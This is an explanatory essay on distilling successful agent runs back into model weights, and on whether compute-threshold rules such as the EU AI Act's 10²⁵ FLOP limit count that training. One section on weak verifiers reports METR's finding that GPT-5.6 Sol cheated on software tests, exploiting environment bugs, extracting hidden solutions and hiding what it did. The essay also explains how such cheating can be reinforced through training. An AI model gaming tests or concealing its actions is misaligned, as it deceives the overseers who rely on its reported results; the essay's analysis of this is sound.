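# Distilling agent trajectories back into model weights, and whether compute limits catch it

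## What is trained into the model, and what compute rules count

Distilling agent trajectories means training an AI model on records of tasks it completed successfully with help. A developer gives the model tools and repeated attempts, keeps the successful runs, and trains the model to reproduce them, hoping it will then need less help. This matters for regulation because several laws and proposals single out AI models by how much computation was used to train them. If very little further training can greatly improve a model, one below the threshold might match models above it.

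### A coding model before and after training

Suppose a developer gives a coding model the text of a faulty file and a report that a booking site refuses customers born on 29 February. In its one attempt, the model corrects the leap-year rule but overlooks a second function that depends on it, and the project's tests fail. The developer then lets the same model search the whole project, open and edit files, run the tests, and try again after seeing the error message from a failed test. On the fourth attempt the tests pass. The developer saves the complete record of this work, does the same for several thousand other bugs, and trains the model on the records that ended in success. The model now fixes a similar bug in an unfamiliar project in one attempt, without tools.

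The example is invented, and its ending assumes a success that a real developer would have to demonstrate. Similar procedures have been published. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) describes a coding model that first attempts tasks unaided. Its developers sort the results into successes and failures, use the failures and the known answers to write hints, let the model try again with those hints, and fine-tune it on the successful runs from both passes. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that operates web pages, and repeats the cycle, each time starting from the improved model.

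In the booking-site example, the model itself changed only once, during training. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers set these weights in stages. In pre-training, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, to produce a general base model. Post-training then refines that model. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on a chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Training on the saved bug fixes is part of post-training.

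Running a trained model is called inference. The weights stay fixed during inference, however long the model works on a problem. All the searching, editing and retrying in the example was inference, so it used computation without changing the model's weights.

A scaffold, the software around the model, made the retrying possible. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) defines a scaffold, or harness, as any algorithm that can call a model. This includes a script that asks for ten answers and keeps the one that passes the tests, and a program that coordinates several copies of a model. An AI agent is a model that a scaffold equips to pursue a goal by taking actions. Agents working on whole software projects follow the pattern in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), in which the agent locates the defect, proposes a patch, runs the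 tests on it and repeats the process.

The record of one such run is called a trajectory. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, defines it as the sequence of actions, observations and reasoning the agent produces between receiving the problem and submitting a solution. A trajectory is often 32,000 tokens or longer (a token is a word or part of one), which is one reason producing thousands of them takes significant computation.

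Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, usually larger and stronger model, the teacher. Bengio and colleagues conclude that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher that already exists, though it can spread advanced abilities quickly. The coding example doesn't quite fit that description, because its teacher is the same model inside a scaffold. Gai and colleagues write this teacher as A[M], where A is an algorithm that repeatedly calls a model M. In the example, the student is M after training on the records. The developer made a stronger teacher by using more inference compute, so no stronger model had to exist beforehand.

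One round of distillation does not take the student beyond what M could already do with its scaffold. But the developer can put the scaffold back on the improved student, which may make a better teacher than before, and train again. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes this cycle as alternating amplification and distillation, and treats AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, as a proof of concept. Ord thinks it is not at all clear that the cycle would work for language models.

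As long as the gain depends on the scaffold, the operator needs extra computation to get it at every use, and a thief who had copied the weights would too. Ord gives this as a reason why heavy reliance on inference makes weights less worth stealing. After distillation, the gain is in the weights, so anyone who copies them gets it too.

### Why regulators count training compute

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is a total, not a chip's speed in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100 processor, running at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Reaching 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would take about 53,000 of these processors a week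 at that speed. In practice it would take more, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule imposes duties on the developer or, in one draft treaty, a ban. Regulators use training compute as a proxy for what the model can do, which matters more to them but is harder to measure. Heim and Koessler, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI, base their defence of the measure mainly on this link, though they acknowledge that it is perhaps the most controversial part. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more compute to train it, a pattern described by scaling laws, and lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A developer who cuts compute to stay under a limit, while keeping the same design and training method, therefore ends up with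 a weaker model.

The other reasons are administrative. Developers can estimate a large run's compute from the size of the model and the quantity of data before training starts, when a regulator can still ask for precautions such as tighter security. Tests of ability can't be run until there is a model to test, and developers can make a model underperform on them, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A company that rents out chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. And because compute is expensive, a high limit leaves small firms and university groups alone. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $70 million in hardware rental, assuming an optimistic price.

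They do not claim the measure is precise. Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. So they want the threshold to serve only as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination. Capability tests would then determine most of what the developer must do.

Distillation bears on their recommendation to count only pre-training compute. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the compute, and developers fine-tune the same base model so often that measuring every version would be a heavy burden. Yet they cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They accept this mismatch and rely on capability evaluations, repeated periodically and for each new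 model family, to deal with it. A regulator who adopted the threshold without the evaluations would lack that check.

A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. They proposed counting, by default, all computation that contributes directly to changing the final model's weights. Even defenders of compute thresholds have not settled what the count should include.

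### Duties on training, none on inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, University of Chester, September 2026) compares the EU AI Act, US Executive Order 14110 and the UK's code of practice for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In all three, training compute triggers the rules, and none of them imposes a duty on inference. This is limited evidence, because the US government has revoked the order, the UK code has no statutory force, and the comparison omits US state statutes. Only the EU AI Act is binding law. Ansari is concerned with inference that serves a model's users. Developers also use inference to make training data, and a rule that imposes no duty on inference may still count that computation as part of training.

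Most of the paper covers what governments could do about inference. Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. For fifteen of the twenty, a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. This finding is limited because Ansari rated the technology, not whether a regulator could rely on it. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, using documentation from four vendors. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five. The ratings don't cover models that people run on their own hardware.

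The favourable ratings also apply only if the operator cooperates and users have no more than medium capability. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a state-level operator, and notes that fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model, though controls on the surrounding platform may survive. A developer who distils trajectories in its own data centre is both the operator and the fine-tuner. Monitoring inference might catch such a project while it is generating runs, but once training has moved the ability into the weights, there may be no unusual amount of inference left to detect.

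### The claim in three steps

The argument that compute rules miss this kind of gain draws mainly on Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford. He gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the EU threshold, whose operator uses ten thousand times more inference and gets the performance of a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. This relies on a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. But the example concerns a model in use, with no further training. Ord says nearly the opposite about inference used during training, which he says would reach the EU threshold. That remark is about a leading laboratory that starts from something like OpenAI's GPT-4o and runs many rounds, and it may not hold for a short loop on a smaller model.

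The claim that distillation escapes compute rules therefore needs its own statement. It has three steps:

1. Amplification: a scaffold that the rules permit makes a permitted model perform better.
2. Transfer: cheap training moves that gain into the weights, so that the model keeps it without the scaffold.
3. Counting: the compute rule does not register the training.

Any of these can be true while the others are false, and an affirmative answer needs all three.

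Amplification is the easiest to accept, though it does not hold for every task. Ord expects extra inference to help most where solutions can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming, and where a person would need a long time. Many methods also reach a plateau, after which more computation does not help. If amplification holds but transfer fails, regulators still have a problem, because a scaffolded model may perform better than its training compute would suggest. A wider definition of training compute would not solve this problem, because it arises at deployment.

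Transfer can fail because the student lacks the capacity. Gai and colleagues illustrate this with the task of finding a route through a network of points. The model only has to say whether one point leads directly to another, while the scaffold records the points reached so far and keeps querying the model until it reaches the destination or has no points left to try. A student given only the network must also do the scaffold's part of the search. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, they prove that no student of fixed depth and reasonable size can do this for every network if it can write out only a short chain of reasoning. A student may still succeed on some networks, or fully replace a simpler scaffold.

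Training may also teach something other than what the developer wanted. A model can learn to work better inside its scaffold without improving outside it, and *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) warns against inferring general ability from a score that developers have optimised for. The compute required matters too. If the gain only fits into a much larger student, the developer must also spend compute on pre-training that student, and the claim would be false even if the gain transferred perfectly well.

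A compute rule can miss this training in two ways. Its definition may exclude the relevant computation, as a rule that covers only pre-training would. Or it may count every operation, but the total may still fall below the limit. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be trained further with about 11 per cent of its original compute before reaching a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Redrafting the definition would fix only the first problem.

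It is debatable what a fuller definition should include. Erben and colleagues identify three uses of compute behind model-generated training data: training the model that produces the data, running that model to produce it, and training the student on the result. When a model learns from its own scaffolded runs, the student's total already includes the compute used to train the teacher. The remaining question is whether to count the inference compute, including what was used on attempts the developer discarded.

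## How agent runs are generated, filtered and trained on

Developers who distil agent runs often discard more of them than they keep. They usually drop all the failed runs and train on the rest. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent failed in 61 per cent of the runs in SWE-smith, a collection of about 25,000 recorded attempts at software tasks. Other choices the developer makes before and after this filter affect what the student learns and how much computation the loop uses.

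### The loop as an algorithm

Call the starting model M₀ and write A[M₀], as before, for that model inside its scaffold. The verifier V is whatever decides that a run succeeded, such as a test suite or a known answer. It returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. In round n, the developer:

1. picks tasks, each with an environment to work in and a verifier V;
2. runs A[Mₙ₋₁] several times on each task and saves the trajectories;
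3. keeps the trajectories for which V returns 1;
4. turns them into training text and marks the tokens the student should learn to produce;
5. trains on that text to get Mₙ;
6. uses Mₙ to generate the runs for round n + 1.

A developer who stops after step 5 of the first round has done rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Repeating the steps with the newly trained model generating the runs makes it expert iteration. If a separate, stronger model generates the runs, that teacher stays the same in every round.

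The best-known version for language models is the "Self-Taught Reasoner" (*STaR*; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, a set of questions with known answers and about ten examples with the reasoning written out. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in a correct answer, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process until the scores stopped rising.

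Each round of training started again from the original model's weights, not the newest model's, to avoid overfitting. The newest model only generated the next batch of data. This makes compute harder to count, because the training done in earlier rounds affects the final model's weights only through the data.

Step 5 can be small. STaR began with 40 training steps and increased that number by 20 per cent each round. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) trained agents for eight rounds of 16 to 96 updates each, using LoRA, which leaves the existing weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

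### Tasks, teachers and attempts

A task is useful for the loop only if something can check the result, which is partly why so much of this work involves code and mathematics. For the booking-site bug in the previous section, the environment would be a copy of the project with the bug still in it, along with the software it depends on, and the verifier would be the project's tests. Other environments are simulations. Gao and colleagues used a text-based household, an imitation online shop, office tasks and questions that need lookup tools. They trained on 3,000 tasks for the household and for the shop, but only 191 for the office.

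The difficulty of the tasks matters more than how many there are. If the model always solves a task, its successful runs contain little that it doesn't already do. A task it never solves produces no successful runs to train on, and Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop eventually stopped solving new problems for this reason. Repeated attempts help with tasks in between. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

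Another way to get a usable run is to help the model. For each question the model had answered wrongly, Zelikman and colleagues told it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there, a step they call rationalization. *Hindsight Hint Distillation* uses hints to help coding agents in a similar way. A scaffold can also help. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library with five ready-made scaffolds. In the simplest, called ReAct, the model reasons, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. Another makes the model write a critique of each failed attempt before it retries, and a third explores several possible actions at each step and can go back to an earlier point.

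Gao and colleagues started the teacher and student as the same model. The teacher stayed fixed and received written guidance about strategy, tools and common mistakes, and the student had to learn to match it without the guidance. The researchers refined the guidance with larger or more capable models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4, and wrote part of it by hand. Outside knowledge can therefore enter a training loop through the guidance, even when no outside model generates the runs that the student imitates.

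### Filtering whole runs or single steps

An outcome filter accepts or rejects each run whole. This takes little compute, because the verifier checks each run only once, but it discards failed runs that may contain many sensible steps. Slinko and colleagues at the software company JetBrains examined 20 trajectories by hand and judged at most 24 per cent of the steps in failed runs to be mistakes. They then tried to keep the good steps.

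A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, labelled every step of 5,000 failed runs as good, unnecessary or harmful, without information about whether the runs had succeeded. The labelling cost $660. Slinko and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-weight coding model on these runs and 5,000 successful ones, but did not train it to reproduce the harmful steps. They left those steps in the model's input so that it could learn how the agent recovered from a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

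Slinko and colleagues tested each trained model seven times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Models trained on all 10,000 runs solved 28.5 per cent of the issues, those trained only on successful runs solved 30.9 per cent, and those trained with the step filter solved 32.2 per cent. The last gain is small, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, and two training runs that differ only in their random seed can differ by 1.1 points on average.

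In their results, a model trained only on 5,000 failed runs solved about 28 per cent of tasks, against 7 per cent for the untrained model, so most of the improvement did not depend on filtering. This is probably because a stronger teacher model had produced the runs. Even when such a teacher fails to fix a bug, its run shows how to search a project, edit files and run tests. A model that learns from its own runs does not get this benefit.

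A step filter depends on how accurately the model labels the steps. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, Claude found 28 per cent of the harmful ones, and about 60 per cent of the steps it flagged were harmful. Applying the same labels to the successful runs as well lowered the score to 29.4 per cent. Slinko and colleagues do not explain why, but the filter may have removed too many steps that the agent needed to succeed.

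### Which tokens the student learns from

The model wrote only part of the text in a trajectory. The rest is the scaffold's instructions, the task and whatever the tools returned. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the student predicts the training text. Lyngkhoi and colleagues write it as

L = −Σ wᵢ log π(yᵢ | everything before yᵢ)

where π is the probability the student gives to token yᵢ, and wᵢ is the weight of that token in the total. Reasoning and ordinary text get a weight of 1. Tool calls get 2, because a malformed call does more damage than an imprecise sentence. Text that came back from a tool gets 0, which engineers call masking.

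Test results are masked from the training loss because the student only needs to read them, and the computer that runs the tests will always supply them. Teaching the student to predict them would devote part of its training to text it never has to write, and might encourage it to invent results instead of running the tests.

The developer must also choose how much of the scaffold to leave in the training text. Zelikman and colleagues deleted the hint from the prompt, so the model trained as if it had produced the reasoning without help. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator* (2023) describes a loop that also deletes the reasoning. The model solves addition problems by writing out the steps, and the next version learns to give the sum directly.

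This choice determines which of two abilities the student acquires. If the developer of the bug-fixing model trains on full trajectories, including the file searches and test runs, the student learns to search and test more skilfully but still needs the tools. To get a model that fixes the bug in one attempt without tools, the developer has to cut those parts out and train on the faulty code followed by the final patch, perhaps with some reasoning in between. The route-finding example of Gai and colleagues suggests that this second ability is harder to learn.

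Formatting also removes evidence of how the developer made the data. In Lyngkhoi and colleagues' library, a search that tried many branches becomes a single path containing only the accepted steps, and nobody can recover the rejected branches from the record. A correction typed by a person looks the same as output from the environment. An inspector who received only the training file could count its tokens but not how many attempts it took to produce them.

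### Why training on successes is a form of reinforcement learning

Regulators and engineers often list supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as separate kinds of post-training. For this loop the difference can disappear. Let p(τ | x) be the probability that the model produces run τ on task x, and let the reward R(τ) be 1 if the verifier accepts the run and 0 if it doesn't. The model's expected reward is its success rate:

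J = Σ p(τ | x) R(τ), summed over all possible runs

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which to change the weights so that J rises fastest. Since ∇p equals p ∇log p,

∇J = Σ p(τ | x) R(τ) ∇log p(τ | x)

A policy-gradient step follows the average of R ∇log p over runs that the model itself produces, where p is the model's probability of producing the run and R is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Failed runs therefore drop out, and the average equals the success rate times the average of ∇log p over the successful runs. Supervised fine-tuning on the successful runs follows the same direction, because it also increases their average log p. Zelikman and colleagues give this derivation for STaR.

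For an agent, log p(τ | x) is a sum with one term for each action and one for each observation. The observation terms depend on the tools, not on the model's weights, so their gradient is zero. The masking described above is therefore mathematically justified.

In the formula, removing the verifier amounts to giving every run a reward of 1. J would then equal 1 whatever the weights were, and its gradient would be zero, so a model that imitates all of its own unaided runs should not change on average. Any improvement must come from the filter, or from a scaffold that makes the runs better than the model's unaided ones.

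The match is exact only for one step, on runs sampled from the current model. STaR departs from this by taking many steps on the same batch and by always choosing the most probable next token instead of sampling. Using hints and scaffolds weakens the match further, because the runs no longer come from the model alone. Keeping one success per task also changes the balance between tasks. With a plain policy gradient, a task that the model solves 90 per cent of the time counts nine times as much as one it solves 10 per cent of the time. If the developer samples eight attempts at each task and keeps one success, the ratio falls below two to one, so harder tasks get a larger share of the training.

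### Where the idea came from

Expert iteration began with games and other problems that require a sequence of decisions. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony et al., 2017) splits learning into planning and generalisation. A tree search slowly finds good plans by looking ahead through possible moves, and a neural network learns to imitate those plans so that it can propose good moves quickly. The network then guides the next search, which finds better plans.

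DeepMind used the same alternation in AlphaGo Zero. At each position the program ran a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually chose stronger moves than the network alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) calls the search a "policy improvement operator", where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. DeepMind trained the network to match the search's move preferences and to predict the winner. Each round improved the system slightly, and the improved system then played better games for the next round of training (DeepMind, 2017).

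AlphaGo Zero could imitate both the winner's and the loser's moves in every game because its search improved each move. A coding agent usually has no search that reliably improves each action. Its run is judged at the end, so much of the improvement that search provides in Go must come from filtering runs by that result.

A year later, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version for tasks that have no clear score and are too complicated for a person to judge directly. Its method, iterated amplification, creates the training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a person answering a question with access to model M, and the developer repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). The 2018 paper reported results only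 in algorithmic environments. The method uses no external reward, so it could in principle extend beyond code and mathematics, but there would then be no test suite or final score to catch mistakes by the amplified system.

Zelikman and colleagues cite expert iteration as an inspiration for STaR. STaR replaces the expert with an answer key, which stays the same in every round.

### Learning from the teacher's runs or the student's own

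In the methods described so far, the student learns from saved runs, which is called offline imitation. This approach has two main alternatives, and the same developer may use all three.

| Method | Who produces the run | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Offline imitation | Teacher | The tokens the teacher wrote |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities for each next token in the student's run |
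| Reinforcement learning | Student | A reward, often a single one at the end |

Distillation gives the student far more information per run than reinforcement learning does. A teacher can give thousands of separate corrections on a 32,000-token trajectory, while a pass or fail at the end doesn't show which action was responsible. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, though. It can also use failures, since most versions compare a run's reward with an average and make below-average runs less likely.

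A weakness of offline imitation is that the student mainly sees situations that a competent teacher got into. Suppose the student makes a mistake in 1 per cent of steps in familiar situations. If it always recovered at once, a 50-step run would contain half a mistake on average. If its first mistake led somewhere unfamiliar and every later step also went wrong, the average would be about 11. This is a worst case, since real agents sometimes recover, but it explains why an early error can do more harm than the error rate suggests.

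Gao and colleagues measured how rarely teachers demonstrate recovery from mistakes. In their teacher's runs, 14 to 19 per cent of the sampled points came after a mistake that was still uncorrected, compared with 83 to 85 per cent in the student's runs. A student trained only on the teacher's runs gets little practice in noticing that something has already gone wrong.

The obvious remedy, having the teacher score the student's own run token by token, produced a lower success rate in the experiments than the alternatives for all three models in all four environments. Gao and colleagues attribute this to half-finished actions, because when the student has already begun a bad command, even a good teacher may have no sensible way to continue it. For one model, the share of appropriate teacher actions fell from 80 to 56 per cent when the teacher had to continue from the student's reasoning and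 half of its command.

A compromise worked better, in which the student acts until some point in the task, mistakes included, and the teacher then writes the whole next action. This gave the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and environment. Agents trained this way were also the best at recovering when the researchers restarted trained agents from situations where an untrained model had gone wrong. Fully on-policy training still helped as a small part of a mixture, especially late in training.

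These results support the argument about compounding mistakes but also limit its importance. The compromise's largest gain over plain offline imitation was under 4 percentage points, and in two of the 12 combinations it did slightly worse. The tasks were short, with a limit of 15 actions in three environments and 32 in the fourth, so mistakes had little chance to accumulate. Gao and colleagues tested models of 8 and 14 billion weights, with a teacher that differed from the student only in its guidance. Saved trajectories are a reasonable choice for a developer with similar tasks, and one batch can train many students.

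### Keeping the lesson outside the weights

Agents can also improve without training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term agent distillation for any lasting transfer of knowledge from one agent to another. It distinguishes methods by whether the knowledge ends up in the model's weights, in reusable objects such as notes and tools, or in the harness.

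In their example, an agent must adapt a project to a new version of a software library. It first replaces an outdated function everywhere. One test passes, but the full test suite shows that the change broke something else. The agent undoes the change, writes a small piece of code that connects the old program to the new library, and runs all the tests again. A developer could train a model on this record, save a note that advises a narrow fix and a full test run, or change the harness so that it always runs the full suite before accepting a patch.

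*AgentDistill* (Qiu, Juan and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent built on a smaller model reuse a teacher agent's tools, without changing the smaller model's weights. The teacher writes small programs while solving problems. The researchers take the programs from successful runs, have a language model rewrite them for general use and merge those that overlap, and give the resulting toolbox to the smaller model's agent. They report better results on medical image questions and on an arithmetic game.

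A toolbox of this kind adds nothing to the model's training compute, so even the broadest definition of training would not cover it. It amplifies what the model can do without changing the weights, though a thief could easily copy the toolbox along with them. The developer can also easily transfer the gains into the weights later by recording successful runs made with the toolbox and training on them.

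### When the filter keeps the wrong runs

Every version of the loop that filters runs by outcome depends on the verifier, and tests can be too weak. Suppose the booking site's only test for the leap-year bug tries to register a customer born on 29 February 2000. A patch that makes an exception for only that date would pass, and the run would enter the training data as a success.

Weak tests do more damage on harder tasks. If tests accept every correct patch and 5 per cent of incorrect ones, about 5 per cent of the kept runs are wrong when half of the attempts are correct, and 31 per cent are wrong when a tenth are correct. On a task that the model can't solve, every kept run is wrong, and 20 independent attempts have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one such run. Repeated sampling is supposed to extend the loop to harder tasks, but with weak tests, a larger share of the runs kept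 from those tasks is wrong.

Tests can also reject correct work, for instance because the agent solved the problem in a way the test's writer did not expect. This wastes the computation spent on the run and biases the student towards the styles of solution the tests allow.

Even a correct result can come from bad steps. The commonsense questions that Zelikman and colleagues used had five possible answers, so a blind guess would pass the filter one time in five. Rationalization makes a correct answer much weaker evidence of good reasoning, because a model that has seen the answer can easily produce reasoning that leads to it. In the software runs that Slinko and colleagues studied, Claude labelled 4 per cent of the steps in successful runs as harmful. If it missed harmful steps at the same rate as in the hand-labelled sample, the true share would be about twice as high.

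*RL-STaR* (2024) proves that incorrect steps can enter the training data in one round, but that the probability of this shrinks as the rounds continue. The proof assumes a simplified model of reasoning and a starting model that is already competent enough, and it covers only steps that are wrong by accident. A shortcut that reliably passes the test earns the same reward as honest work, so nothing in the training loop makes it less likely.

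Agents do find such shortcuts. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent harness. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

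The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs. Counting them as failures, its normal rule, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval that R&D World reports as 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because leaving them out removed data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

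METR was measuring a finished model and did not train on the runs, but a developer who runs the loop must also decide how to treat each suspicious success. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, counting the run as a failure has the same effect as leaving it out, because the student isn't trained on it in either case. In reinforcement learning, a run that counts as a failure can make cheating less likely, while an omitted run has no effect.

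Either way, the developer must first detect the cheating. Even with access to the model's unedited reasoning, METR could classify only the cheating it noticed. A loop that filters thousands of runs using only an automatic test would keep every cheat that passes. The next model, trained on those runs, would be more likely to cheat, and it would generate the data for the following round. If the developer measures progress with similar tests, the cheating will also raise the score and can look like a gain in ability.

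## Counting the compute of a distillation loop

A distillation loop uses generation compute to produce the runs, including those the developer discards, and update compute to change the weights. Generation takes more compute when the developer is selective about which runs to keep, but both can be tiny compared with the compute that went into the model before the loop began.

### Two operations to process a token, six to train on it

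To process one token, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP per weight. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change and takes about twice as much compute as this forward pass. Training on one token therefore takes about 6 FLOP per weight. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) give both figures in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses them to compare reinforcement learning with further training on text.

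Only the weights, or parameters, used in the calculation count toward compute. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*.

Let G be the number of tokens in all the runs, a the acceptance rate (the share of those tokens that the developer trains on), and E the number of epochs, or passes through the kept data. N is the number of active parameters. Then

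generation compute = 2 × N_teacher × G

update compute = 6 × N_student × a × G × E

and dividing one by the other gives

generation / update = N_teacher / (3 × a × E × N_student)

When a model learns from its own runs, the two model sizes cancel, and the ratio of generation compute to update compute is 1 / (3aE), where a is the fraction of tokens kept and E is the number of epochs. With a single epoch, generation takes more compute than the update if the developer keeps less than a third of the tokens. If the developer keeps them all, the update takes three times as much compute as generation.

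The tokens in G include the test results and file contents that the tools returned, because the model has to read them. Masking these tokens during training saves little compute, because later tokens depend on them and the forward and backward passes still have to process them.

The acceptance rate is the share of tokens kept, which can differ from the share of runs kept. Suppose a quarter of the runs succeed, but the failed ones are twice as long because the agent keeps trying until it reaches a limit. A developer that keeps only the successful runs then keeps 14 per cent of the tokens. Cutting the tool use out of the training text lowers the rate much further. If the developer wants the model to fix bugs without tools and keeps 2,000 tokens from each successful 30,000-token run, the acceptance rate falls to just under 1 per cent, and a single-epoch update takes a thirty-fifth as much compute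 as generation.

LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, saves less compute than its reputation for efficiency suggests. Each frozen weight still requires about 4 FLOP per token, as Erben and colleagues point out, so a LoRA update takes roughly two-thirds of the compute needed to update all the weights.

A verifier that is itself a model uses additional compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) counts this separately from generation and updates. Checking answers by rule takes almost no compute, but Wilhelm and Kao also had a 7-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter one. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the judge uses more than twice as much compute per token as the model that wrote the reasoning. In the runs that earned the highest reward, updates took about 72 per cent of all compute with rule-based checks and about 44 per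 cent with the judge. These figures are not a general rule, because Wilhelm and Kao varied the shares on purpose and used mathematics problems with one family of models. But differences like this are why they want developers to publish the breakdown along with the total.

### What happens when the model rereads its own history

An agent works in turns, and before each action the scaffold sends the whole history back to the model. With prompt caching, the system stores the intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed, so the model processes only the new tokens each turn. Without caching, the model reprocesses the whole history each turn.

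Without caching, a model running for T turns of equal length processes one turn's worth of text on the first turn, two on the second, and T on the last. The total is T(T + 1)/2 turns' worth, compared with T with caching. The model therefore processes each token (T + 1)/2 times on average, which is 15.5 times for a 30-turn run and 50.5 times for a 100-turn run.

Developers have a strong reason to use caching, since repeating the work has no benefit. But caching needs memory, and a scaffold that edits or summarises earlier parts of the history invalidates some of the cache. Real loops may therefore fall somewhere between the two figures. Training normally avoids the repeated work by processing a whole run in one pass. But if the developer turns every step into a separate training example with its full history, the compute for the update is multiplied in the same way.

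Even with caching, the 2-FLOP rule leaves out the compute used by attention, the part of the calculation in which each new token draws on all the earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the history. Epoch AI estimates that attention takes as much compute as the parameters once the history reaches about 50,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3 70B, but only about 5,000 in DeepSeek-V3. In a run that grows to 100,000 tokens, the average history is about 50,000, so generation would take about twice the compute given by the 2-FLOP rule for a model like Llama and about eleven times for one like DeepSeek-V3.

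For most models, attention increases the compute for generating a long run and for training on it in about the same proportion, so the ratio between the two barely changes. DeepSeek-V3 is an exception because it uses a more compute-intensive form of attention during generation than during training.

### Three worked loops

The following examples use caching and one epoch, and they ignore attention.

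In the **small loop**, a model with 32 billion parameters makes 40,000 attempts of 30,000 tokens each, and the developer keeps a quarter of them. The model generates 1.2 billion tokens:

generation = 2 × 32 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁹ = 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

update = 6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 0.3 × 10⁹ = 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The whole loop takes 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a university group could afford. One A100 processor running at its rated speed would finish it in five days, and eight A100s, each running at a fifth of that speed, would need about three.

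In the **search-heavy loop**, a model with 40 billion active parameters works on 300,000 tasks and makes 64 attempts at each. An attempt takes 100,000 tokens, and the developer keeps one success per task, assuming that every task produces one. The model generates 1.92 trillion tokens, and the developer trains on 30 billion:

generation = 2 × 40 × 10⁹ × 1.92 × 10¹² = 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

update = 6 × 40 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10⁹ = 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

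Generation now takes about 21 times as much compute as the update. The whole loop would take about a month on 1,000 A100s running at a fifth of their rated speed. If each run had 100 turns and nothing were cached, generation would take 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 78% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

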